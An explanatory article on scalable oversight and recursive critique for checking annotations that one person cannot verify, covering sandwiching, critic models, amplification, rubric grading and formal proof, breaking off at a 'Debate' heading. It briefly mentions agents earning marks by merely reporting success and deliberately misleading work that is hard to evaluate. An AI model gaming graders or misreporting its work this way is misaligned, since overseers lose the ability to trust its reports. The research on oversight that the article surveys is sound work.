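# Recursive critique: checking annotations that are too hard for one person

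## Labels that one person cannot check

Recursive critique is a method for checking work that is too long or too specialised for one person to check directly. A model criticises an answer, that criticism is itself criticised, and a person decides only the narrow question that remains. The method matters most for annotations, which are the labels, grades, preferences and step-by-step marks that people or models attach to answers. Developers train AI models to produce more of whatever the annotations mark as good, and test them using the annotations as the answer key. A wrong annotation therefore rewards a mistake in training and penalises a correct answer in testing.

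Annotation is increasingly model-assisted, meaning that a model drafts or informs the annotation and a person approves, corrects or rejects it. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which one model labels every item, a second estimates how likely each label is to be wrong, and people review only the most suspect labels, up to a fixed budget. On most of the datasets tested, models trained on the resulting labels came within 2% of models trained on fully human labels, and the method saved up to 90% of the human annotation cost. The items were mostly everyday ones, such as photographs of cars and short emotional texts. The calculation treats the human label as the true one, an assumption that is fair for a photograph of a car but fails when the person cannot tell whether the label is right.

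### How a lone checker fails

A checker may lack time. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked people four-choice questions about stories of some 5,000 words and allowed them five minutes, though each story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The participants got 49% right, but any educated reader could have answered the questions given an afternoon.

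A checker may also lack expertise. The same researchers gave other participants questions from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. These participants had no time limit but could not search the web, and they answered 57% of the questions correctly.

The hardest case is an argument that the checker could not follow even with unlimited time and textbooks. This case is very hard to test in an experiment, because someone has to know the right answer to score the checker. But it is the case that worries people who expect AI systems to outperform the best human specialists.

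### A proof of forty steps

In this example, the annotation is a model's grade of "correct" for a 40-step proof in a branch of mathematics that few people know. The checker is a mathematics graduate who can usually tell whether a step follows when given that step and the lines it relies on, but who cannot judge the argument as a whole. Step 23 divides both sides of an equation by x − 2, and x may equal 2. The checker does not know that the proof fails there and that the grade is therefore wrong.

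Checking all 40 steps in order is less reliable than it looks. If the checker judges each step correctly 99% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of judging all 40 correctly is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. Some faults also don't lie in any single step. For example, step 31 may apply step 8 to a case that step 8 never covered, or all 40 steps may be sound but prove something slightly weaker than the theorem.

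If the checker approves the grade, a wrong answer passes, which is called a *false acceptance*. Rejecting a sound proof only because a step looked odd would be a *false rejection*. Any method needs to be scored on both errors, since a checker who rejects everything never makes a false acceptance.

### Checking and producing

The hope of helping the checker rests largely on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. To factor 8,633 by hand, one tries the primes in order until reaching the 24th, 89, which divides it. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. The same multiplication refutes the claim that 8,633 is prime. A *witness* is a short piece of evidence, like this multiplication, that exposes an error and that a person can check without reading the rest of the work. For the proof, the witness is x = 2.

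Jan Leike, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, described this idea as the common theme of oversight methods in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Evaluating work should be easier than producing it, and an assistant makes evaluation easier still. The assistant's own output is an evaluation, so it should in turn be easier to evaluate. Leike's example was a software bug, which is hard to find but should be much easier to confirm once a model has pointed to it. Leike's team tested this by asking people to tell passing programs from failing ones without running any code. Leike called the result a resounding "maybe" because people with a model critic did better on average, but the error bars were so wide that the difference might be noise.

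Checking an answer tends to be easier than finding it, but there are exceptions. Someone told only that 8,641 is prime must repeat all 24 divisions, one for each prime below its square root, to be sure. Mathematicians can write short certificates that a number is prime, but somebody has to supply one. Claims that nothing is wrong are often hard to check for the same reason. "The proof has no gap" doesn't direct the checker to any particular step, whereas "step 23 fails when x = 2" does.

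### Critiques and what judges them

A *critique* is a written claim about what is or isn't wrong with an answer. One critique of the proof might read: "Step 23 divides by x − 2, and x may equal 2." A *critique of critique*, written C², is a judgement of whether the critique is right. It might read: "Step 9 assumed that x is greater than 2, so the division is safe." The next level, C³, is a judgement of the C², and might read: "Step 9 made that assumption only for the first of two cases, and step 23 belongs to the second." Recursive critique continues in this way, with each level judging the one below. The *judge*, meaning the person or weaker model that gives the final verdict, now has to compare steps 9 and 23 but does not have to check the other 38, provided that the critiques have focused on the right steps.

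*Meta-verification* is closely related to recursive critique. A verifier is a model that reads an answer, reports problems and gives a verdict. Meta-verification checks whether those problems exist and whether they justify the verdict. Suppose a verifier fails the proof because of a misspelt name in step 4. The misspelling is real but doesn't justify failing the proof, so meta-verification rejects the report, even though the proof should fail for another reason.

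*Decomposition* replaces one hard judgement with several easier ones and then combines the answers. For the proof, this could mean 40 questions of the form "does this step follow from the lines it cites?", plus one on whether the last line is the theorem, which the other 40 cannot cover. The proof would pass only if every answer is yes.

### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Checking the proof is a small instance of *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully evaluate. The term also covers the methods researchers propose for it, which range from plain conversation with a model to elaborate contests between models. These methods are hard to test on a proof that nobody can grade, because there is no way to tell whether a method led the checker to the right grade.

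The usual solution is *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants use the model to reach answers without the experts' help, and the experts then score the results. In the running example, the graduate would choose a grade with a model's help, and a specialist in the field would then say whether it was right.

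Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version on the two tasks described above, using existing answer keys in place of live experts. Participants could question a chat model however they liked.

| Task | Person alone | Best result, model alone | Person with model | Published estimate for experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% | 90% |
| Long story, five minutes | 49% | 67% | 77% | 94% |

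The model's help improved results but left a large gap. The experiment was also small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants per task after the researchers dropped one from each group for doing too well unaided. Participants saw the right answer after each question, which nobody supervising a truly unfamiliar system would. The confidence figures are more troubling. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54% to 80% with the model's help, and when the participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Some participants accepted plausible but false claims because they had little means of checking them, which is how false acceptances happen in annotation.

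Sandwiching is still in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to "vibe coding", where a user describes software in plain language and a model builds it. The user lacks the attention or skill to check the software, and the aim is to get a result close to what an expert's supervision would achieve. Leike pointed out that sandwiching cannot last forever, because eventually there will be no better-informed people left to hire. A more immediate problem is that the experts' answers may be wrong.

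### Audits of expert answer keys

Some error in benchmarks is normal. *Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, which is relevant to the table above. It also describes an audit of 15 benchmark sets, mainly for Arabic, that removed 5.3% of 69,168 items overall and 18.2% of the items in one medical set.

Labels on harder questions seem to be much less reliable. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used test of 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to be difficult for the strongest models. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, report that reviewers were told not to bother verifying an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes or they lacked the knowledge. Bowman and colleagues set the same five-minute limit to stop people from reading a short story. In a later audit by the exam's makers, experts disagreed with the answer key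 on 15.4% of the public questions. In biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer counts as disagreement.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the whole exam much more thoroughly. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the written solution separately, several models attempted each question eight times for comparison, and in-house experts made the final decision. Only 668 items passed unchanged. The team revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the written solution, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. Among the mathematics items that did not pass at first, 36.8% of the answers and 65.9% of the written solutions were judged invalid. A solution could be judged invalid for missing assumptions or bad notation as well as for false inferences. The written solution is the part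 of the exam most like the 40-step proof, and scoring normally ignores it. On the 689 uncertain items, the organised specialists were in much the same position as the lone checker, because some items would have needed knowledge that the team did not have and its experts could not agree on others.

A third group, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), reviewed 98 of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* These were the questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every try. The reviewers were physics PhD students, who also saw a preliminary review by an AI model. They attributed 86 of the 98 failures to a defective question or reference solution, a category that includes ambiguity. That is 43% of the 202, and the true share could be higher, since nobody reviewed the other 104. Two reviewers looked at 84 of the questions and disagreed on 24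 about whether the question or reference solution was defective at all. A third review settled these disagreements. Excluding all 24 would still leave at least 62 defective questions, or 31% of the 202.

One answer key in that set gives −√2 for a ratio of the form (1 − cos a)/(1 − cos b). The reviewer traced the mistake to the last line of arithmetic, and the correct value is 2 − √2. The question concerns starlight and relativity, but once someone points out the error, a reader can confirm it without knowing relativity, because 1 − cos of an angle is never negative and so the ratio can't be either. A critique ought to work well for this kind of error, but it is hard to say how many of the other 85 are like it.

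*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces faulty solutions and mistaken preference labels from older datasets into newer benchmarks that copied them unchanged. Models have begun to audit answer keys. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 judged the keys of 612 medical questions, most of which leading models had disagreed on or all missed. It flagged 136 questions, and 125 of those flags stood. The flagged questions are now open to clinicians, who will decide whether the model's written criticism of each answer is right.

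### Four views

There are four main views on how to help someone in that position. Proponents of recursive self-critiquing, in which models write the critiques at every level, hold that a critique is easier to judge than the answer, and a critique of that critique is easier still. Others would split the answer into parts that a person can judge, or have two models debate until only one small point remains in dispute. A third group would train meta-verifiers, models that check whether the problems in a critique are real, so that people do much less of the checking. Sceptics reply that some judgements cannot be built from smaller ones, so a person could answer every small question about the proof correctly and still grade it wrongly.

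## The case for critiques of critiques

Proponents of recursive self-critiquing start from the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. A critique is also work that someone has to produce, by going through an answer, deciding where it fails and describing the failure, so judging a critique should be easier than writing one. The same reasoning applies to judging a critique of a critique (C²), and to each level above that. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, state this as two hypotheses, one for the first step and one for its repetition. Their example is a complex mathematical proof, which is hard to review directly but more manageable once a critique has picked out the key steps.

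The advantage is smaller for a critique that reports no error, because the judge has no particular step to check. Each level could also be a little easier to judge than the one below without any level becoming easy enough for the mathematics graduate.

### Recursive reward modelling

The idea grew out of *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a proposal made largely at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The proposal starts with a person giving feedback on a model's behaviour. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict that feedback, and the first model is then trained to score well on the predictions. This fails when the person cannot tell good behaviour from bad.

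They propose *recursive reward modelling* as a remedy. The person trains a simple model, A₁, in the ordinary way. A₁ then helps the person evaluate A₂, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on. To train a model that writes fantasy novels, for example, the person would use helpers that summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Most educated people could do these jobs, so a person can supervise the helpers directly.

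The scheme assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note an exception for questions with very few possible answers, such as yes or no, where checking an answer can take as much work as finding it. They argue that asking for an explanation solves this, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. They leave open whether errors accumulate. A small mistake in A₁ might cause a larger one in A₂, or training might dampen it, for instance by using models that look for such mistakes.

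Leike later defended the assumption in an essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He cites NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where writing a paper takes upwards of 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. But two committees that each accepted one paper in four at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so the 77% is weaker evidence than it sounds. Leike also gives counterexamples, such as a signature, which is easier to write than to authenticate, and warns that work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than honest work.

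### Models that write critiques

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tried the first step of the recursion at OpenAI. They trained a language model on human-written critiques of short summaries that each covered one aspect of a text. Labellers then looked for flaws in new summaries, and found about 50% more when they could see up to eight of the model's critiques than when they worked alone.

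That figure could just mean that people accepted bad criticisms. To check, the researchers had writers put a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw in some summaries. Labellers working alone found the flaw 27% of the time, compared with 45% for those with the model's help. The share of their critiques that the summary's writer considered valid barely changed, from 73% to 71%. The labellers were in effect already judging critiques, because they had to decide which of the model's suggestions to use. But the task took a person at most about ten minutes, and Saunders and colleagues caution that gains on an easy task might not carry over to harder ones.

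They also compared a model's ability to generate an answer, to detect that an answer is poor and to put the flaw into words. To measure all three on a common scale, they had the model write two summaries and kept the one judged better. In one version, they chose using the model's own score for flaws. In another, a person chose by judging how serious the flaws in the model's written critiques were. Choosing by the model's score gave better summaries than choosing by the critiques, which suggests that the model could detect flaws it did not articulate. This gap stayed about the same as models grew. On addition and reading-comprehension questions, however, choosing by the critiques gave better results.

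This gap matters because a critique of a critique can only judge what the critique contains. If a model detects that step 23 is wrong but writes about step 4, the person checking the critique may never look at step 23. Leike found the gap surprisingly small and reported that later attempts had struggled to demonstrate it cleanly, but was worried that it did not shrink with model size.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) moved from summaries to code written by ChatGPT. Its critic model, CriticGPT, was trained on people's ratings of critiques. Rating a critique of unfamiliar code is difficult, so contractors first planted subtle bugs in the code and described them, so that they knew at least one thing a good critique should mention. On code where the bugs were ChatGPT's own, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.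 The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique.

CriticGPT also found errors in ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second annotators who re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse to begin with, and some reviewers may have believed a mistaken critique.

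Mistaken critiques were common. CriticGPT invented bugs much more often than people did, and critics that listed more problems tended to catch more real bugs but also invent more false ones. Human-model teams did better on this trade-off. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and invented fewer. They often deleted comments and less often added any, so they contributed largely by judging individual criticisms. This is probably the best early evidence that people can do C² usefully, although the teams still invented more bugs than people working alone.

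The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI planned to build models like CriticGPT into its process for collecting human feedback. Saunders and colleagues had listed "critiquers of critiquers" as future work, and McAleese and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether critique could support further steps of recursion. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike expressed similar uncertainty about scalable oversight ideas in general. Wen and colleagues tested such steps in 2025, first with people at every level, then with people judging models' critiques, and finally with models alone.

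### The protocol

In Wen and colleagues' formulas, Q is the question, T is a piece of written reasoning, and A is an answer. The superscript gives the level, and the subscript distinguishes the two pieces of work at that level.

- Response: R(Q) → (T⁰, A⁰)
- Critique: C¹(Q, R₁, R₂) → (T¹, A¹)
- Critique of critique: C²(Q, R₁, R₂, C¹₁, C¹₂) → (T², A²)
- Level n: Cⁿ(Q, R₁, R₂, …, Cⁿ⁻¹₁, Cⁿ⁻¹₂) → (Tⁿ, Aⁿ)

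The process starts with two separate responses to the question. Two critics each read both responses, compare them and give their own answer with reasons. A C² judge reads the question, both responses and both critiques, and also gives an answer. For C³, a second C² judge does the same, and the C³ judge reads everything that came before.

Every level therefore answers the original question instead of giving a verdict such as "the critique is right". This helps because showing that a critique is mistaken does not show that the answer is correct; the answer may have some other flaw. But it also means that a judge who ignores the critiques and works out the answer alone is still following the protocol. The judge's task becomes narrower only if the judge relies on the critiques to decide where to look.

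Judges may accept a consensus or reject both sides, unlike in debate, where two models argue for opposing answers. The tests with people used only multiple-choice questions, which come close to the exception that Leike and colleagues made for questions with few possible answers. A critique should be easier to judge than to produce because of its written reasoning, so the guidelines for human annotators class a critique as low quality if it only says which response it agrees with.

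### One question at every level

The guidelines include a reading-comprehension question about a Chinese text on traditional crafts. The reader must choose which of four options does not reflect the value of passing these crafts on. Option A is the use of ploughs, harrows and hoes; B is the making of medical pottery and bamboo utensils; C concerns papermaking, printing and dyeing; and D concerns folk arts such as shadow puppets.

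The first response chooses A on the grounds that this option is about using tools rather than craft. The second chooses B because the text mentions kitchen pottery but not medical pottery.

Both critiques choose B. They agree with the second response that "medical pottery" does not match the text. They also point out that the passage quoted in the first response describes farm tools as bearing the marks of handicraft, which counts against A.

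The guidelines give two examples of a good C², and both choose B again. One only endorses the point about pottery. The other adds that one critique's argument against A is weak, because "marks of handicraft" need not mean traditional craft, but that the answer is still B.

The printed example stops there. A C³ judge would see these two C² judgements and everything below them, and would have to decide whether the objection about handicraft matters. It doesn't, because the mismatch over pottery is enough to decide the question.

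The example shows the method working as intended, because a reader can check one phrase in the text without weighing all four options. The second response had already supplied this phrase, which is the witness. The critics had a real disagreement to settle, but the C² and C³ judges had almost nothing left to decide. A question on which the two critiques disagree would test the higher levels better.

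The instructions for models contain a simpler example, asking which element has atomic number 6. The sample output at C³ bases its conclusion that carbon is right on the agreement of both reviewers and both judges. This is close to counting votes, which a critique of critiques is supposed to improve on.

### Cost and baselines

Adding levels adds work, which might improve accuracy however people organise it. Wen and colleagues therefore count the effort behind everything that feeds into a judgement. They assume that one piece of work at any level takes about as much effort as one response. A critique takes 3 units of effort, because it needs two responses and the critique itself. A C² needs two responses, two critiques and the C², which makes 5 units. A C³ adds two more pieces, which makes 7.

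The times recorded for people support the assumption fairly well, even though a C³ judge has far more to read than someone answering the question from scratch. In the two tasks that reached C³, the average times for all seven pieces add up to the time needed for 6.4 responses on an English exam and 7.1 on a mathematics exam. People apparently saved about as much time on thinking as they spent on extra reading. A nominal limit of 20 minutes per question at every level may also have kept the times similar.

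The assumption is less safe for models. If all texts are equally long, a model giving seven separate responses writes seven texts and reads only the question. A C³ also requires seven texts, but across the whole process the critics and judges read 18 texts besides the question: four for the two critiques, eight for the two C² judgements and six for the C³. Reading a text takes a model less compute than writing one, but it still takes some.

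The first baseline is *majority voting*. It takes the most common answer among several pieces of work at a lower level, breaks ties at random, and uses the same total effort as the judgement it is compared with.

| Total cost, in responses | Responses that vote | Critiques that vote | C² judgements that vote | C³ judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | – | – |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | – |
| 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

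These numbers follow from sharing the lower levels. Two responses and five critiques of them take 2 + 5 = 7 units of work. The formula printed in the paper divides one total amount of work by the other, which would give only 7/3 critiques, but the paper's example and its sampling scheme for models both use five. With sharing, five critics who read the same two wrong responses may all be misled by them, a problem that the vote among seven separate responses does not have.

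The second baseline, *naive voting*, pools the answers from all the levels below and takes the most common one. It tests whether a judge does better than following the consensus. At the first level there are only two responses and a coin toss settles any disagreement, so on average naive voting is exactly as accurate as a single response. At C² it gives the two responses the same weight as the two critiques, so it can do worse than one critique if critiques are more accurate than responses.

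Neither baseline tests the most obvious alternative, which is to have someone read four or six independent responses and then give an answer. A vote uses only the final answers, not the reasoning behind them. If people do better at C² than a vote does, the benefit may come from reading several worked attempts, even if none of them is a critique.

### Why higher levels might be easier

Wen and colleagues suggest three mechanisms. The first is that higher levels of critique shift attention from specific details to more abstract principles of evaluation. This fits badly with their proof example, where the critique helps because it identifies key steps. In the crafts question, too, the answer depended on one kind of pottery. A judge who moves away from details may reward the critique that sounds more careful, even if it is false.

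The second mechanism is that each critique structures the next judgement, so the judge builds on earlier analysis instead of starting afresh. This is more convincing, and it would explain why extra reading need not take extra time. But judges also inherit whatever the earlier analysis missed. If both critiques of the proof discuss step 9 and neither mentions step 23, a C² judge who builds on them will look in the wrong place, whereas one who started afresh might find the error.

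The last mechanism is comparison. People are often better at judging which of two things is superior than at judging how good one thing is on its own, and Wen and colleagues cite research on educational assessment to support this. This is a good reason to expect a gain in moving from judging responses to judging critiques, because comparison first enters at that step. It does not explain why C² should be easier than C¹, because both compare a pair.

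Comparison also requires at least one good response in the pair. Suppose each response is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent. Both responses are then wrong 16% of the time, so a judge who always picks the better one is right 84% of the time. If the two responses always fail on the same questions, as two runs of one model might, the same judge is right only 60% of the time. Judges may reject both responses, but then they have to solve the problem themselves.

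Of the three, structured context seems the strongest, but it depends on the critiques pointing to the right place. In the experiments, people generally became more accurate at higher levels of critique, though their accuracy sometimes fell when they judged models' work. Models on their own mostly struggled to improve on their first responses.

### Weak critics that train stronger models

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent version that requires less of the critic. A weak model comments on a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model revises it. The critic only has to suggest a useful direction, such as checking a boundary case, without misleading the stronger model. For the proof, "check whether you ever divide by zero" would be enough. The critic does not have to solve the problem or say whether the answer is right.

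The researchers first tried this without any training. On 60 competition mathematics problems, a strong model solved 71.7% on the first try and 75%, or two more problems, after comments from a critic that could solve only 40%. The gains were larger on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. When success on any of 16 attempts counted, the strong model's score rose from 77.8% to 90.8%.

Much of that gain may come from the model taking a second look at its own answer rather than from the critic. When the researchers reused the worst critiques, choosing where possible ones that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the strong model still reached 88.0%. But the experiment had no condition in which the model revised without a critique, so it couldn't test this explanation. On hard science questions, the worst critiques left the model slightly below its score without any critique,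 83.3% against 83.8%.

Jin and colleagues then used the critiques for training. In each round, the strong model answers, the weak model comments, and the strong model revises. A filter keeps the useful critiques. The strong model then learns to match, without seeing the critique, the probabilities it gives each word when it can see the critique. On IFEval, this raised average accuracy from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% in the best of ten rounds but fell back to 39.3% by the last. The science test had only 121 questions, so its result is weak evidence of lasting improvement.

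The filter checks whether each critique is relevant and useful, which is a form of C². It also keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct, which requires an answer key or another reliable check. This works for exam questions with trustworthy keys, but the 40-step proof lacks such a check, and the weak critic does not reliably judge whether the revised proof is correct.

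## The case for splitting the answer into parts

Recursive critique keeps the 40-step proof whole and adds commentary, so a C³ judge has more to read than the graduate had at the start. Proponents of decomposition would divide the proof so that nobody has to judge more than a small piece. Some would check every piece and combine the results, while others would have two models argue over the proof and show the judge only the piece in dispute.

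### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes *iterated amplification*, the best-known scheme for building a hard judgement out of easier ones. It is meant for questions that a person can neither answer nor grade, such as which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. A person can still split such a question into smaller ones about cost, capacity and the groups each design would serve badly. Copies of the model being trained answer these, and the person combines their answers into an overall verdict, which the model then trains on as its label.

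The model starts by answering at random, so at first the only good labels are for questions the person could answer unaided. Once the model has learned those, copies of it can help the person answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns from those answers. Nobody supplies an answer key at any stage. The scheme assumes that a person working with several copies of the model does at least slightly better than a single copy.

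Christiano and colleagues tested splitting questions into parts on five artificial tasks. In one, the model is given how a shuffle rearranges 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after, for example, 13 such shuffles. It splits this into two questions about six shuffles each, then looks up the last move. On all five tasks, the model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

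However, these experiments involved no people. The researchers wrote a program to split each task, and they acknowledge that the results provide no evidence about whether people can split up real problems.

### Judges who see one step

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran an experiment with human participants, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. Whether the claim was true or false, the expert supported it with subclaims, and supported each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review saw a single step, either a subclaim with its quotations or the main claim with its subclaims, and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only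 if every step passed.

Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full two-level argument, the method accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones, so its overall accuracy was 69%. That figure is inflated because Ought chose the settings for combining judgements after seeing the data. Under another plausible setting, accuracy was 59%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Simpler arguments that went straight from quotations to the main claim reached 65%, and Ought could not tell whether the extra level had helped.

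The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that the reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. Together they seemed to support the claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations, and quoting the review could not show what was missing from the argument. A one-sentence critique would have been enough to explain the gap. Ought examined nine false claims that had passed under one of its settings and found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them.

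### Summaries of summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), a paper from OpenAI, applied decomposition to whole novels. A program cut each book, typically over 100,000 words long, into about 200 passages. A model summarised each passage, then summarised batches of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and continued until one summary remained. Labellers judged each summary only against the text it was made from, so they could train the model without reading the books. Wu and colleagues estimate that feedback on whole-book summaries would have cost over 50 times as much per item.

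For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, but human-written summaries scored much higher on average.

Many of the summaries the model assembled read like a list of events rather than a story. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance, but the model had only that passage as input and reported a marriage proposal. The summaries can also miss resentment that builds up through small details, because each detail is too minor for a chapter summary and the higher-level summaries are written without the original text. A labeller comparing any one summary with its input might reasonably approve each omission.

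Some of these errors reflect the models of the time. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens, or around 1,500 words, so splitting the text helped the model as well as the labellers. A model that can read a whole novel should not mistake a dance for a proposal, but a labeller who checks its work in small pieces still might make that mistake.

### Grading by a tree of criteria

In current annotation, decomposition often takes the form of a *rubric*, a list of criteria that graders mark separately. *PaperBench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning research, arranges its criteria in trees. Each tree starts with the goal of reproducing a paper and branches into narrower requirements until it reaches single items. According to a survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the papers' original authors helped write the rubrics, which contain 8,316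 separately scored items.

*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends the approach to other sciences. The graders first re-run the agent's work and freeze the outputs, so an agent cannot earn marks merely by reporting success. A model, GPT-5.6-Sol, then marks the items that need scientific judgement. If leaf *i* has weight wᵢ and receives a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, the score for a stage of the work is the weighted average:

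score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Partial credit makes sense for a project that an agent can half finish, but not for a proof. With 40 equally weighted steps, the proof with the bad division in step 23 would score 97.5% (39/40), while Ought's rule that every step must pass would correctly fail it. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) describes a milder version of this problem. Of 770 attempts at biological data analysis, 94.2% earned some credit on a rubric, but far fewer earned credit for the final result. Attempts with very high rubric scores had correct results more often, but small or moderate differences in score were weak evidence of differences in scientific quality.

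Someone also has to write the tree. *PaperBench* found that the best models of early 2025 struggled to write reliable rubrics from start to finish, and that model-written rubrics were hard for people to review. *AutoSOTA* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes the tree, splitting criteria into pass-or-fail tasks until an item's weight falls below a threshold or the tree reaches its maximum depth. Neither stopping rule depends on whether a grader could easily judge the item. Building a tree seems to help with coverage. In *From Structure to Validity* (2026), models that built one recovered detailed criteria that a flat list could miss. But graders working through a rubric have no reason to look for a fault that none of its items mentions.

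### Experts who only rule things out

Work can also exceed one person's expertise because it spans several fields. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, divide the judging by field instead of dividing the answer. Their method applies to multiple-choice questions in which each option falls in a different specialist's field, such as a diagnosis that could be a heart condition, a cancer or an infection. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with the patient but can often rule out a heart condition.

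For each question, the researchers' protocol has one randomly chosen specialist judge whether the option in their field is correct. A "yes" gives the correct answer, while a "no" only rules out one option and is called a *complementary label*. These weaker labels are enough to estimate a model's accuracy, even if nobody knows the right answers to those questions.

Let K be the number of options, A the model's unknown accuracy, and q the share of "no" questions on which the model avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. When the model is right, it always avoids that option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist has ruled out one of the same K − 1 at random. The two coincide with probability 1/(K − 1). So:

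1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1)

Rearranging gives the estimator:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose specialists review 400 diagnoses with four options each. On average, they will answer "yes" to 100 and "no" to 300. If the model chose the ruled-out option in 30 of those 300 cases, q is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%. Each error the specialists catch therefore represents three errors in total.

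This multiplication makes the estimate noisier. In the example, its standard error is 5.2 percentage points. It would be 2.6 points if the model's developers had the correct answers to all 300 questions. Matching the precision of full answers takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many complementary labels, which here means 1,157 instead of 300. Adding the 100 "yes" answers lowers the standard error to 3.4 points. The method needs many more labels when there are many options and the model is weak. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, it takes 71 complementary labels to match one full answer.

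The specialists' own mistakes grow in the same way. If 2% of the "no" answers wrongly rule out the correct diagnosis, the estimate in the example falls from 70% to about 66%. Yin and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, because they generated their labels from known answers instead of asking specialists. Their experiments mainly confirm the arithmetic. On a set of medical abstracts, for instance, the combined estimate was 69.7%, against 70.4% from full labels. The researchers also used the weak labels to guide an automated search for better ways to organise AI agents, and the systems it found beat hand-designed ones on three tests.

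The method's main limitation for annotation is that it grades a model rather than individual answers. Among the "no" cases in the example, specialists would catch only a third of the wrong diagnoses. The method also needs a fixed list of options, which the 40-step proof does not have.

### When a computer checks every part

In a *formal proof*, the author writes every inference in a language, such as Lean, that a computer can check, so nobody has to check the steps. The computer would reject step 23 if it cancelled x − 2 without a proof that x − 2 is not zero, and step 31 if it applied step 8 to a case that step 8 does not cover. People still have to check that the formal statement of the theorem means what they intend.

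The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is an extreme example. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), published in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it in November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months. The statement is short: apart from the known zeros at the negative even numbers, every zero of a certain function has real part one half. A mathematician can compare that sentence, and the definitions it relies on, with the formal version without reading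 the proof.

Very few annotations can work like this. No formal language would let a computer check that a summary is fair or that a diagnosis fits the patient's history.

### Debate

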